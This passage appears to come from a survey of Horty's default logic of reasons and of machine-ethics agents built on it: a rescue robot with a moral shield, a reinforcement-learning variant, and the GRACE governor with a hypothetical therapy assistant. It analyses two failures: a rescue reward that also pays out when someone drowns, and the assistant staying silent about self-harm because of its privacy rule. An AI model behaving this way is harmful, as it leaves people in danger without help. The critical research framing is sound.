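If the swimmer starts to struggle, the rules stay the same but Calm is no longer in W. The calm rule is then not triggered, so the urgency rule binds and the robot ought to attempt the rescue. If the programmer had forgotten the precedence rule, the calm-swimmer case would have two proper scenarios, one with the urgency and rescue rules and one with the calm and wait rules.

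The same method can express Ross's exception for trivial promises and very great goods by making it the premise of a ranking rule. Such premises could also describe the likely outcomes of each act.

A priority order cannot represent some distinctions that people make. In one of Nair and Horty's examples, Eric and Susan see Tweety from a distance, and Eric says that Tweety is a bird while Susan says he isn't. We might then learn that Eric's eyesight is poor, which weakens his testimony, or that Susan's is particularly good, which strengthens hers. Either discovery can put Susan's testimony above Eric's, and if theirs are the only two reasons, the ranking is the same in both cases. The difference can affect the ranking only when there is a third witness to compare them with.

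Variable priorities also remove the guarantee that one-step rules have a proper scenario, which holds when the ranking is fixed and the facts are consistent. Suppose there are just two rules, both always triggered, and each concludes that the other is stronger. If the reasoner accepts neither, both bind. If it accepts one, that rule's conclusion ranks the other higher, and the other then defeats it. If it accepts both, it contradicts the first axiom. So no scenario is proper. A programmer can avoid this by sorting the rules into levels and letting each ranking rule compare only rules on the level below, as in the bridge example. The reasoner can then settle the top level first and work down.

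The agents built for the bridge setting do not use variable priorities. Baum and colleagues use a fixed priority theory. The agent in a later thesis, *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025), learns its ranking from feedback, but that ranking does not vary with the circumstances. This could matter in a case the thesis describes, where people who fall into the water cannot get out by themselves but don't drown. The robot has a duty to pull them out, but no finite delay violates it. The thesis uses the case to show that safety constraints cannot enforce every duty. The case is also a reason not to always rank rescue above waiting, since a short delay would do the person in the water little harm and would keep the robot from pushing someone off the bridge.

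Adding the calm rule to this agent would require a third label, for a calm swimmer, as well as a new ranking. The thesis suggests recording in each state how long a person can stay afloat, but the agent reasons only from labels for whether someone is on the bridge and whether someone is drowning.

### Reasons that lose their force

Suppose that an object looks red to you. Normally this is a reason to believe that it is red. If a reliable friend tells you that the object is not red, you have a stronger reason to believe the opposite. If you instead learn that a red lamp is shining on the object, you can no longer tell its colour from how it looks. The lamp is no evidence that the object isn't red, because a red object would also look red under it.

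The philosopher John Pollock called the first kind of defeat *rebutting* and the second *undercutting*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a rebutting defeater is a reason to believe that the conclusion is false, while an undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the usual connection between premise and conclusion holds in this case. After a successful rebuttal you believe that the object is not red, but after undercutting you have no opinion unless you have other evidence.

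Pollock treated undercutting as a separate form of defeat. Horty keeps only the ordinary form and adds a predicate, Out, to the language. Out(δ) means that rule δ is excluded from consideration. It can be the conclusion of a default rule, such as

RedLight → Out(looks-red rule),

where the looks-red rule is LooksRed → Red. A rule δ is in Excluded(S) if W ∪ Conc(S) ⊢ Out(δ). The only other change is to the definition of triggering:

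- **Triggered(S)** contains every rule δ in D such that δ is not in Excluded(S) and W ∪ Conc(S) ⊢ Prem(δ).

The definitions of conflict, defeat and binding do not change. If W contains LooksRed and RedLight, the only proper scenario consists of the red-light rule. Its belief set contains neither Red nor ¬Red. In the staged version of the test, exclusion has to be relative to the complete scenario, as conflict and defeat are, because the reasoner has excluded nothing at stage 0.

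In Horty's example, one drug makes everything look red and a second drug is an antidote to the first. Taking the antidote excludes the rule about the first drug, so the looks-red rule applies again and you may conclude that the object is red.

The same distinction applies to reasons for action. Suppose nobody is on the bridge and a lifeguard has already reached the person in the water. The person would still drown without help, but the robot no longer has a reason to attempt a rescue. The rule LifeguardThere → Out(rescue rule) expresses this. The robot then has no obligation and can deliver its package. If a stronger reason had defeated the rescue rule instead, the robot would be obliged to do something incompatible with the rescue, such as keeping out of the lifeguard's way.

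Defeat and exclusion also differ in whether a rule's premise remains a reason. A defeated rule is still triggered, so its premise is still a reason. *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (2026), which describes another agent architecture based on Horty's logic, counts it as an advantage that stronger considerations can override reasons "without elimination". An excluded rule is not triggered, so its premise is not a reason and the rule cannot defeat any other rule. Ross's lingering duty makes sense after a defeat, but less sense after an exclusion, because the excluded duty never had any force in the situation.

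Exclusion also helps with the cases that caused trouble for Horty's refined definition of defeat. In the Microsoft case, the rule NewEmployee → Out(general employee rule) excludes the generalisation about employees. Similarly, Larry's job as a public defender can exclude the rule about lawyers, and the fact that he rents can exclude the rule about Brentwood residents. The two specific rules then both support the conclusion that he is not rich.

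### Exclusionary reasons

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz had described something similar in practical reasoning. In his example, which Nair and Horty retell, Colin has to decide whether to send his son to a private school. The school would give the boy an excellent education and a more varied group of friends. But the fees are high, and Colin worries that sending him there would undermine his own support for public education. Colin has also promised his wife that he will consider only reasons that bear directly on the boy's interests when making decisions about his education.

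Raz thought that this promise is a second-order reason for Colin to leave certain ordinary reasons out of his deliberation, rather than one more reason for choosing the private school. He called such reasons *exclusionary*. If the promise were simply a strong reason for choosing the school, it would favour the school even if the teaching there were terrible, but as an exclusionary reason it would not, because bad teaching is one of the things Colin promised to consider.

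Horty simplifies the case to three rules:

- GoodEducation → Send
- UnderminesPublicEducation → ¬Send
- ¬Welfare(δ) → Out(δ)

The third rule represents the promise and excludes any rule δ that does not concern the son's welfare. This excludes the second rule, so the only proper scenario contains the first and third, and Colin ought to send his son to the school. Because of his promise, he does not have to decide whether a good education is more important than public schooling.

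*Variable Priorities and Exclusionary Reasons in Input/Output Logic* (2018) compares Horty's framework with two rival logics of reasons and finds it broader, because it covers both the relative strength of reasons and the choice of which to consider.

### Is exclusion just a very low rank?

Many philosophers have thought we don't need a separate device for exclusion. Stephen Perry described an exclusionary reason as one that gives other reasons zero weight, and Mark Schroeder analyses undercutting as an extreme case of weakening. Horty once held a similar view, on which a rule is excluded if its priority falls below a threshold. He now rejects it because it implies that whenever a rule is excluded, every weaker rule is excluded too.

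In his counterexample, a captain orders you to do something, a major orders you not to, and a colonel orders you to ignore the major. The major's order outranks the captain's, but the colonel has cancelled only the major's order, so you should obey the captain. If the colonel's order worked by giving the major's order a negligible rank, the captain's order would rank even lower and would lose its force too.

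In other cases the lower-ranked reason does seem to go as well. Suppose that one mathematician claims to have proved a conjecture, a more reliable one claims to have proved its negation, and a third, the most reliable, says that the second is too unreliable to be trusted. If the second is too unreliable, the first must be as well. Horty handles such cases by adding a statement to W:

(Out(δ) ∧ δ′ < δ) ⊃ Out(δ′).

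The case of the officers seems decisive, since a single counterexample is enough to show that excluding a reason is different from ranking it low. The case of the mathematicians shows only that when a reason is unreliable, the reasons ranked below it are unreliable too, whereas cancelling an order does not cancel the orders ranked below it.

Numerical systems also have trouble with exclusion. *Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability* (2019), which gives moral principles weights, suggests that certain principles might need infinite weight if a setting requires reasons that silence others. But a principle with infinite weight always determines the choice, whereas Colin's promise does not favour either option.

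Another question is whether a weaker reason can exclude a stronger one. Suppose Eric says Tweety is a bird, and Rachael, who is less reliable, says Eric is unreliable. Nair and Horty can see why strength should not matter here, since Rachael is talking about Eric rather than the bird. But it still seems odd that a less reliable person's statement should be able to exclude a more reliable person's.

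Pollock's theory does not allow a weak undercutter to exclude a strong reason. He argued that a belief that is unjustified by one standard of justification must also be unjustified by any higher standard. If a weak undercutter could exclude a strong reason, raising the standard might remove only the undercutter, and the belief would become justified again. Horty accepts this result and gives an example from legal evidence. A court with a low standard might hear a jailhouse informant who discredits a good witness, while a court with a higher standard might refuse to hear the informant and so rely on the witness.

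Horty lets a weaker rule exclude a stronger one, which seems right for evidence but not for orders, since a captain should not be able to tell you to ignore a colonel. He tentatively suggests that the stronger rule should conclude both "do this" and "this rule is not excluded", and says that it then wins. But by his definitions, the scenario with only the captain's rule is also acceptable, because the colonel's rule is excluded there, so it is not triggered and cannot defeat the captain's. A safer repair is to put ¬Out(colonel's rule) among the facts in W, which makes the captain's rule conflicted in every scenario.

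A reason can exclude itself. If Eric says that he is unreliable, his statement is a reason to disregard itself. In Horty's logic, a rule δ of the form A → Out(δ) has no proper scenario when A holds, because the rule binds if the reasoner leaves it out and is excluded if the reasoner accepts it. Nair and Horty acknowledge that Pollock's theory accounts for this case and Horty's does not.

### From holism to particularism

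The philosopher Jonathan Dancy uses cases like these to argue that moral thought does not depend on general principles. He starts from *holism* about reasons, the view that a fact can be a reason for an act in one case and no reason, or a reason against it, in another. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, the fact that an act would give people pleasure is usually a reason to do it, but it counts against the act if they would be enjoying someone's suffering. Dancy also describes facts that strengthen, weaken or disable reasons.

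Dancy argues from holism to *particularism*, the view that there are no true general moral principles. A principle such as "the fact that an act gives pleasure counts in its favour" seems to imply that pleasure always counts in the same direction. If holism is true, neither pleasure nor anything else a principle might mention always does so, and all such principles are false. The argument applies to Ross as well as to believers in exceptionless duties, because Ross holds that a promise always counts in favour of keeping it, even when other reasons outweigh it.

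In a 2007 paper also called *Reasons as Defaults*, Horty uses his logic to answer this argument. A default rule is general, but its premise is a reason only when the rule is triggered, and this depends on what else is true. Take three rules:

- Pleasure → Act
- Pleasure ∧ Cruel → ¬Act
- Cruel → Out(first rule)

If only Pleasure holds, it is a reason for the act. If Cruel holds as well, the first rule is excluded and the second one binds. The rules are the same in both cases, but pleasure is a reason only in the first. Holism can therefore be true even if general rules produce every reason.

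A particularist might object that these rules don't fully reverse the reason. In the cruel case, the combination of pleasure and cruelty is the reason against the act, while pleasure alone only stops being a reason. To get a full reversal, we can replace the second rule with Pleasure → ¬Act and add a rule that normally excludes it. Cruelty then excludes both this excluding rule and the original rule Pleasure → Act, so pleasure itself is the reason against the act in the cruel case.

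This success also gives the particularist a better objection. The theory now contains both Pleasure → Act and Pleasure → ¬Act as general rules, so we can infer little from either one about what pleasure favours. The direction in which pleasure counts depends mostly on the rules about exclusion, which presumably have exceptions too. We can write further rules for those exceptions, but unless some rules exclude each other in a circle, a finite list must contain rules that no rule excludes. The premises of those rules count in the same direction whenever they hold. A particularist would deny that any moral consideration behaves like this.

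Thomason, who calls Horty's approach more moderate than Dancy's, makes this objection harder to answer by asking what distinguishes evidence against a default rule from an exception to it. He doubts that anyone has a good answer. If every apparent counterexample can count as an exception, it is not clear what someone claims when they say that a default rule is true.

Philosophers still disagree about what defeasible logic means for particularism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy agrees with Horty that defeasible logic can give general rules an indispensable role despite Dancy's holism. It reports that John Brunero (2022) has worked out principles of defeasible reasoning implicit in Dancy's programme, while Markos Valaris (2020) argues that such logics, being formal, miss the deeper significance of particularism.

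Horty's reply shows that particularism does not follow from holism, because his rules are general and the reasons they produce are holistic. It does not show that a finite set of such rules captures morality, and particularists can still deny that one does. If they are right, a robot, which has only a finite set of rules, will eventually meet a case that needs an exception nobody has written, and someone will have to correct the robot.

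## From obligations to actions in a learning agent

Horty's logic produces conclusions such as Wait or Rescue, which a robot cannot execute directly. In the bridge setting it can make only six kinds of move, and a rescue may take a dozen moves. The agent therefore has to work out which obligations bind it in its current state and which moves are compatible with them. Baum and colleagues describe an agent that does this. Two later designs by members of the same group change how the agent turns obligations into behaviour.

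### One decision at the bridge

Suppose the robot is standing on the shore directly north of the bridge. Someone is on the bridge field in front of it, and someone else is drowning further south. The robot has learned the wait rule and the rescue rule, and ranks the rescue rule higher.

The decision starts with the state's labels, here OnBridge and Drowning, which the agent copies into the background information W.

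It then has to find out whether Wait and Rescue exclude each other in this state. Both are action types, which describe an act in morally relevant terms without specifying the moves that carry it out. A single movement can fall under several action types. *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* credits this point to the philosopher Donald Davidson and gives the example of a movement that is at once moving a finger, pulling a trigger and committing murder. Similarly, one step south can both begin a rescue and push someone off a bridge.

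Baum and colleagues identify each action type with the set of all move sequences that realise it from the current state. Only the first move of each sequence matters for the next step. If First(φ) is the set of moves that begin at least one sequence realising φ, then in their example:

- First(Rescue) = {south}
- First(Wait) = {north, east, west, idle, pull out}

So waiting does not require the robot to stand still. It can walk along the shore, as long as it stays off the bridge.

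A set of triggered rules is in conflict if no move is in the first-move set of every conclusion. For each conflicting set, the agent adds to W the statement that it cannot fulfil all the obligations together. Here the first-move sets of Wait and Rescue share no move, so the agent adds ¬(Wait ∧ Rescue). If the drowning person were within reach of the shore, "pull out" would be in both first-move sets and the agent would not add this statement.

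The agent now has the default theory of the bridge dilemma. It tests every scenario, and as before, the only proper one contains just the rescue rule.

The last step is to build the *shield*. The term comes from safe reinforcement learning, where a shield is a filter that keeps a program from making moves that could lead to unsafe states. The moral shield contains the moves that are compatible with every obligation in the chosen scenario:

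Shield = the intersection of First(Conc(δ)) for all rules δ in the scenario.

In this case the shield is {south}. The robot has to step onto the bridge, which pushes the person there into the water. If the wait rule were ranked higher, the shield would contain the other five moves, and the robot's ordinary policy would choose whichever of them it expected to serve the delivery best. (If the agent has not yet learned a ranking, both scenarios are proper and it picks one at random.)

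A shield built this way always leaves at least one move. If the accepted obligations had no first move in common, they would contradict W, and the scenario would not be proper. If no rule binds, the shield leaves all six moves.

The rewards for deliveries do not affect the shield, so raising them cannot lead the robot to ignore a drowning person. If someone reverses the ranking, the shield changes at once, without retraining.

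Emery Neufeld and colleagues had built an earlier moral filter, a "normative supervisor" that uses a theorem prover to check an agent's moves against a set of rules. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, Lisa Dargasz's thesis, classifies it as a shield that intervenes after the agent has chosen a move. The moral shield instead removes moves before the agent chooses. Neufeld's rules are also fixed in advance, while the agent of Baum and colleagues starts with no rules and learns them from feedback.

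### Why a filter is not enough for a rescue

A filter on the next move suits the duty not to push people off bridges better than it suits the duty to rescue them. Suppose the drowning person can stay afloat for twenty steps and the robot needs eight to reach them. A sequence that begins with idling or a step in the wrong direction can still end in a rescue. By the definition above, these moves are in First(Rescue), so the shield allows them until there is no time to spare. Baum and colleagues avoid this in their example by treating a step towards the drowning person as the only way to begin the rescue.

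The problem is worse if there is no deadline. Dargasz explains this with a distinction from the theory of program verification, between safety properties and liveness properties. A property P of an infinite sequence of states is

- a *safety property* if every sequence that violates P has a finite beginning after which no continuation can satisfy P;
- a *liveness property* if every finite sequence has some continuation that satisfies P.

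Roughly, a safety property holds if something bad never happens, and a liveness property holds if something good eventually happens. "The robot never pushes anyone into the water" is a safety property, because a single push violates it permanently. In the variant of the bridge setting where people in the water cannot get out but do not drown, "the robot eventually pulls them out" is a liveness property, because it can still come true after any finite delay.

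A first-move filter therefore cannot enforce a liveness property. In this variant, as long as the robot can still reach the person, every move begins some sequence that ends in a rescue. The shield therefore removes no moves, and the robot can postpone the rescue forever.

When people do drown, "nobody drowns" is a safety property, and Dargasz shows how one could treat it as a constraint. The environment has one cost for pushing someone and a separate cost for someone drowning, and the programmer sets a limit for each. If both limits are zero, the dilemma may leave the robot with no permissible move. If the limit is zero for pushing and one for drowning, the robot gives priority to not pushing. But Dargasz thinks it is debatable whether a duty to rescue is a constraint at all. It seems more natural to her to say the robot has to switch tasks.

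### Moral goals take control

Dargasz's agent therefore sorts its obligations into *moral constraints*, such as not pushing people off the bridge, and *moral goals*, such as rescuing people. The two types differ in which actions count as compliance.

For a constraint, the compliant moves are those that a safety component rates as sufficiently unlikely to lead to a violation. If the chosen scenario contains only constraints, the agent uses its delivery policy to choose among the moves that comply with all of them. For a goal, the agent has a separate policy trained to achieve it, and the only compliant move in each state is the one that policy selects. If the chosen scenario contains a goal, the agent follows the goal's policy until the obligation no longer binds.

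Training also gives the agent an incentive to rescue people promptly, which the filter did not provide. Dargasz argues that it is morally better to rescue someone sooner than later, so a moral goal is naturally an optimisation problem. Since later rewards count for less, an agent rewarded for rescues gets a higher return by making them sooner.

Dargasz proves that an agent can give control to a policy trained only to rescue without breaking a constraint that the agent has also accepted. Suppose that the policy's move did not comply with the constraint. It is the only move that complies with the goal, so no move would comply with both obligations. The agent would then have recorded in W that they exclude each other, and no proper scenario could contain both.

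The proof is valid, but it depends on allowing each goal only one move, and this restriction can create conflicts where there were none. Suppose the robot is standing next to a short bridge, which is occupied, and a longer bridge to the east is empty and still quick enough for a rescue. Under Baum and colleagues' definition, First(Rescue) contains both south and east. East also complies with the wait rule, so there is no conflict and the robot takes the empty bridge. In Dargasz's agent, the rescue policy selects the shorter route, south. No other move counts as rescuing, so the agent records a conflict, the rescue rule defeats the wait rule, and the robot unnecessarily pushes someone into the water. This case can arise in Dargasz's simulator, which allows up to three bridges.

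Using a trained policy also brings back some of the difficulty of writing rewards. In the simulator, the rescue policy receives its reward when the number of people in the water drops to zero. Dargasz describes this as a reward for having rescued everyone, but the simulator also removes people from the map when they drown, so the formula as written gives the same reward when the last person in the water drowns. The missing condition is easy to add. Without it, the reasoning unit would correctly identify an obligation to rescue, but the policy that carries it out would have learned to treat an early drowning as equivalent to a rescue.

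### GRACE and the therapy assistant

The label Drowning has the same value whether one person is in the water or five. When the robot pushes someone off the bridge to reach a swimmer, there are two people to rescue, but the label doesn't change. *GRACE* ("Governor for Reason-Aligned ContainmEnt"), which Felix Jahn and colleagues designed, avoids this problem by using rules with variables. A rule such as Drowning(x) → Rescue(x) has a separate instance for each person in the water.

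Before GRACE applies Horty's logic, it replaces the variables in its rules with the particular people, places or requests that it has observed. A ranking between two rules also applies to their instances. Two instances of the same rule remain unranked, so the logic does not determine which of two drowning people to rescue first.

The example that Jahn and colleagues develop is TherapAI, an imaginary therapy assistant based on a large language model. In their Case 2, it has two rules:

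- **Privacy rule:** Sensitive(x) → Protect(x)
- **Wish rule:** Wish(x) → Follow(x)

The first rule requires the assistant to protect any private information. The second, the wish rule, requires it to do whatever the patient explicitly asks. The wish rule ranks higher, so a patient can presumably ask the assistant to pass on private information.

In Case 3, a patient writes that they are going to the park and will hurt themselves. The message reveals where the patient will be, which counts as private, so the privacy rule is triggered. The patient has not asked for anything, so the wish rule has no instance. The assistant's only obligation is to protect the location. It cannot usefully alert anyone without revealing the location, so it does nothing.

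This result is terrible, but it follows correctly from the assistant's rules, which don't cover self-harm. An overseer reports that the assistant should have alerted the emergency services because the harm was foreseeable. GRACE then adds a third rule, Foreseeable(x) → Report(x), and ranks it above the privacy rule. (The new rule and the wish rule are still unranked relative to each other, so they tie if the patient also asks the assistant not to intervene.) Next time, the assistant would raise the alarm. But the correction comes only after a patient has announced self-harm and received no help, so nobody should deploy such an assistant without a good set of initial rules.

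GRACE divides each decision among three modules:

- The **Moral Module** applies the rules to what the agent has observed and produces a list of permissible action types.
- The **Decision-Making Module** contains the original agent, for example a language model, and proposes a move that is both useful and permissible.
- The **Guard** checks the proposed move. It would block a call to report self-harm, for instance, if the number did not belong to an emergency service.

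Jahn and colleagues object to the usual practice of training a single policy to be both useful and moral. They call this the *flattening problem*. If such a policy behaves badly, it is hard to tell whether it had the wrong values or chose the wrong means. In GRACE, one can check separately whether the list was wrong and whether the agent departed from it. The original agent can have almost any design, since only the Moral Module has to use explicit logic.

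The paper is not precise enough about how the Guard uses its list of action types. The Guard accepts a move if it fits *some* type on the list, which is right when the types are alternatives. But suppose the assistant has to protect a patient's diagnosis and also follow the patient's wish to talk about something else. If these are separate items on the list, the Guard would accept a reply that changed the subject but disclosed the diagnosis. The list should instead contain one item that requires both. The shield of Baum and colleagues avoids this problem because it keeps only moves that comply with every accepted obligation.

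### What researchers have built and tested

Baum and colleagues presented their agent as a formal proposal and left its evaluation to later work. Dargasz built a first version and tested it in simulations of the bridge setting, where the agent learned rules from feedback and followed them.

There is less evidence for GRACE. The therapy cases are thought experiments. Jahn and colleagues also cite two pieces of software that Dargasz released in January 2026, one for reinforcement learning (rbama) and one for language models (guardiance). They say these show that the approach is feasible, but they give no measurements from either. When the paper appeared in conference proceedings in July 2026, it still described empirical evaluation as future work. The planned tests concern how much the moral reasoning reduces performance and adds computing time, how reliably the agent obeys its rules, and whether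 it can learn from real human overseers.

Other recent work combines some of the same components. *A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025) develops a proof system for agents that reason by default about norms in a changing environment, and it cites Horty as a predecessor. *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI* (2026) joins a language model to several formal logics, though not to Horty's. In one of its examples, there are reasons for and against giving a treatment, and a further fact undercuts one of them. The chosen logic of obligation has no way to represent undercutting, so the language model restated the fact as a claim that, when the fact holds, the reason for one of the acts takes precedence. The logic could then derive an obligation to give the treatment.

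The paper treats this as a success, and the conclusion was valid. But the language model turned a reason that cancels another into a reason that outranks it. Since an outranked reason can still defeat others, this change could alter what the agent ought to do in a larger set of rules.

### Labels and action types supplied by hand

Someone has already made many of the moral judgments before these agents begin their formal reasoning. In the bridge setting, the simulator supplies the labels. A real robot would have to infer them from cameras and microphones and would sometimes be wrong. In TherapAI, some component has to classify "the park" as private information and a remark about self-harm as serious. If it misses the threat, the agent never applies the reporting rule, however well people have ranked it.

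Baum and colleagues also assume that the agent knows the first moves of every action type in every state, which is a lot to assume even in a small world. On a grid of 50 fields, a robot and two people can be in 125,000 combinations of positions, and someone has to specify which moves begin a rescue in each one. A short program can do this on a grid, where distances are easy to compute, but it is much harder to specify which sentences begin the act of respecting a patient's autonomy. Baum and colleagues call learning the links between action types and first moves "an interesting and challenging direction for future work".

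Dargasz's agent learns part of the mapping from obligations to actions, since its moral policies and filters are neural networks trained in the simulator. This saves labour but weakens the guarantee that the agent's actions comply with its obligations. The logic can still show that an obligation binds, but whether a given move complies with it depends on what a network has learned.

### Conflicts that the first move does not show

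Two obligations can share a first move even though no sequence fulfils both. Suppose one person is drowning to the west of the robot and another to the east, and there is time to save only one. Each can stay afloat for one step longer than the robot needs. The robot could therefore waste a step and still complete either rescue, so First contains idle for both obligations. The agent records no conflict, both obligations bind, and the shield allows only moves that waste a step. After that step the robot has no time to spare, the two sets of first moves no longer overlap, and the agent uses the ranking to choose between the obligations.

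If people drown at predictable times, the robot's idle step does no harm, because it can still save one of them. But Dargasz's simulator can also make people drown at random, and then someone could die because of the idle step. The robot idles even if it already has a ranking that favours one of the two rescues, because a ranking has no effect until the robot has recorded a conflict.

The obvious remedy is to compare whole sequences and record a conflict if none of them fulfils both obligations. However, with six possible moves at each step, there are about 60 million ten-step sequences. When outcomes depend on chance, no sequence guarantees a rescue, so the agent also has to decide how probable success must be for a sequence to count as fulfilling an obligation.

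Checking obligations only in pairs can miss a conflict among three or more. Baum and colleagues check rule sets of any size for conflicts, but Dargasz states her definition for pairs. Suppose that only three moves are available and that each of three constraints forbids a different one. Any two of the constraints leave one move open, but all three together leave none.

The test also mishandles obligations that the robot cannot fulfil. Suppose the swimmer will drown in three steps and the robot is eight steps away. No sequence achieves the rescue, so First(Rescue) is empty and the agent adds ¬Rescue to W. The rescue rule can no longer bind, but it is still triggered and ranks above the wait rule. Adding its conclusion, Rescue, to W produces a contradiction, which entails everything, including ¬Wait. On the simple definition, the rescue rule therefore defeats the wait rule. Neither rule binds,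 so the shield allows the robot to walk onto the bridge and push someone off while continuing its delivery.

Horty's refined definition prevents this, because a stronger rule can defeat another only if adding it leaves the scenario consistent. Before applying the ranking, a programmer could also remove every rule whose act is impossible. In Dargasz's agent, the set of moves for a goal is never empty, because the rescue policy always selects a move. But the robot could push someone aside on its way to a rescue that can't succeed.

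### The cost of checking every scenario

Baum and colleagues' procedure tests every subset of the agent's rules. Twenty rules have 1,048,576 (2²⁰) subsets, and the agent repeats the test at every step. Rules with variables make this worse because each rule can have several instances. In GRACE, four rules that each apply to five people give twenty instances.

Default reasoning is computationally hard in general. Even checking whether a set of statements in propositional logic is consistent is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Deciding whether an arbitrary theory in Reiter's logic has any extension is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, which computer scientists believe is harder still. Jahn and colleagues describe defeasible logics as computationally tractable, but they do not give a complexity bound for GRACE.

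The agents at the bridge are much easier to handle than the general case because their rules go directly from facts to acts. An agent can ignore every rule whose premise is not among the labels, so if only six of its twenty rules are triggered, it has 64 scenarios to test. It can also store and reuse the result for each combination of labels and exclusions, since the bridge setting has few such combinations.

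It can even avoid testing scenarios altogether. With a fixed ranking and the simple definition of defeat, and as long as the first-move test is the only source of incompatibility, the agent can proceed as follows:

1. List the triggered rules and remove the defeated ones.
2. For each of the six moves, collect the remaining rules whose obligations allow that move.
3. Discard any collection that is contained in a larger one.

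The remaining collections are exactly the proper scenarios. This is because a set of obligations is consistent with W if and only if some move complies with all of them, and a proper scenario contains as many undefeated rules as consistency allows. There are at most six proper scenarios, however many rules the agent has. With twenty rules, the agent compares at most 190 pairs of rules for defeat and looks up 120 combinations of a rule and a move.

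A language model has no such short list of moves, since its next output could be almost any text, so GRACE would have to use the slower method of accepting compatible undefeated rules one at a time. For twenty rules, this takes at most twenty consistency checks and finds one proper scenario, which is all the agent needs to act. If the agent shuffles the unranked rules first, it can reach any proper scenario, though not necessarily with equal probability.

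## Settling conflicts by numbers: weighted reasons and moral rewards

Horty's ranking records that one rule is stronger than another, but not by how much. Many philosophers and computer scientists think the size of this difference often decides a conflict of reasons. Some give each reason a numerical weight and compare the totals. Others put moral value into the rewards from which an agent learns, so the agent never has to reason explicitly about obligations.

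### When weaker reasons join forces

Suppose Ann and Ben are both drowning beyond the bridge. The robot can save both by crossing, but one person is standing in the way. A programmer who agrees with Ross that not injuring people comes before helping them might give the reason to wait a weight of 3 and each reason to rescue a weight of 2. If only Ann were in the water, the robot should wait, because 3 is greater than 2. With Ben there too, the reasons to rescue add up to 4, so the robot should cross.

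A ranking based on the same weights gives a different result, because the wait rule defeats both rescue rules. The robot would wait even if a hundred people were drowning. Horty's refined definition of defeat doesn't help, because rules can jointly defeat another rule only if each is stronger than it. Alcaraz, Knoks and Streit (2024), in *Estimating Weights of Reasons Using Metaheuristics*, object that Horty's partial order has "no natural way to model the aggregation of weights".

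A defender of ranking can reply by adding a rule for the joint case:

- Drowning(Ann) ∧ Drowning(Ben) → Rescue(Ann) ∧ Rescue(Ben)

If this combined rule ranks above the wait rule, it defeats the wait rule and the robot crosses. The logic allows this because the rank of a combined rule does not have to follow from the ranks of its parts.

Without weights, an agent may need many more rules. Ten different reasons for an act have 1,013 combinations of two or more, and each combination may need its own rule and its own place in the ranking. With five reasons on each side, there are 961 ways in which some of the reasons for an act can conflict with some of the reasons against it. Ten weights, one for each reason, settle all of them. A rule that applies when at least two people are drowning covers every pair of swimmers. But counting works only for reasons of the same kind, and someone still has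 to decide how many swimmers it takes to outweigh two or three people on the bridge.

Adding up weights can also give the wrong answer. If a late parcel has a weight of 0.01 and a life has a weight of 100, then 10,001 late parcels outweigh a life. Weights are called Archimedean if enough lighter reasons always outweigh a heavier one. *Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability* calls for this property in health care, where it seems plausible that many small discomforts can outweigh one larger pain. The property is much less plausible for parcels and lives, where a ranking gives the better answer without extra rules.

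### Heat, rain and double counting

Plain addition also goes wrong when reasons affect each other. In a stock example, heat and rain are each a reason not to go for a run. If each has a weight of 2, adding them gives 4 against running in hot, rainy weather. But rain cools the runner, so the two together may favour a run.

In Horty's logic this takes three rules:

- Heat → ¬Run
- Rain → ¬Run
- Heat ∧ Rain → Run

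The third rule ranks above the other two and defeats both. Being able to rank a combined rule anywhere is useful here, though it was a heavy burden when the reasons simply added up.

Addition can also count the same thing twice. Suppose two bystanders tell the robot that Ann is in trouble. Their reports together are better evidence than either alone if both of them saw her, but not if the second is only repeating what the first told him. A simple sum gives the same total in both cases. Reasons for action have the same problem. Ann is drowning and will die without help, but these are not two separate reasons to rescue her.

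People who favour weights can accept all of this and let a reason's weight depend on what else is true. Alcaraz and colleagues do this in a model with separate mechanisms for strengthening, weakening and cancelling a reason.

### Estimating weights from judgments

In the model of Alcaraz and colleagues, every reason has a default weight. An *amplifier* increases this weight, an *attenuator* reduces it, and an *undercutter* sets it to zero. Each option's score is the total final weight of the reasons for it minus that of the reasons against it. The options with the highest score are permissible, and if there is only one, it is required.

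In their example, you have promised your mother to eat a piece of cake. Your niece is hungry, but earlier that day she stole a toy from another child. The promise and your own pleasure each have a weight of 2 in favour of eating the cake. Her hunger, with a weight of 3, and her pleasure, with a weight of 2, favour giving it to her. The theft has a weight of 3 against giving it to her, since it seems unfair to reward stealing with cake. Eating scores 4 and giving scores 2, so you have to eat the cake.

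Suppose your niece sincerely regrets the theft. Her regret is an attenuator of weight 2, which reduces the weight of the theft from 3 to 1. Giving now scores 4 as well, so both options are permissible. If your mother then releases you from the promise, its weight drops to zero, eating scores only 2, and you have to give your niece the cake.

The weighted model can also handle the case of the run. Heat and rain can each undercut the reason the other provides, while a further reason, based on both facts together, favours running. So a weighted model also needs something like a combined rule, but only where reasons interact, whereas a ranking needs one even where reasons just add up.

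Alcaraz and colleagues estimate the weights from cases in which the permissible options are already known, using a *genetic algorithm*, a search method modelled loosely on natural selection. It starts with ten candidate lists of weights, all set to 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 5. Each list's fitness is the number of training cases in which it gives exactly the right set of permissible options. The fitter lists tend to survive, some of the others exchange parts with each other, and random changes introduce new weights. After 100 rounds the algorithm returns the best list.

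The experiments used computer-generated judgments rather than human ones. The researchers generated a random network of considerations with hidden weights, drew 500 cases from it and calculated the right answers. The algorithm was trained on 200 of these cases and then predicted the answers to the other 300. It got about 90% of them right with 50 considerations and more than 80% with 100.

Alcaraz and colleagues compared four formulas for the effect of amplifiers and attenuators. One adds and subtracts, one multiplies and divides, and two mix these operations. They also replaced the answers in up to 40% of the training cases with random ones. In a separate test, they skipped the learning and gave every consideration the same weight.

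| Formula | Accuracy with clean data | With 40% random answers | With equal weights, no learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 90.3% | 90.6% | 62.0% |
| Multiplicative | 92.1% | 92.6% | 69.1% |
| Mixed, first version | 94.7% | 94.7% | 72.6% |
| Mixed, second version | 94.6% | 94.2% | 72.5% |

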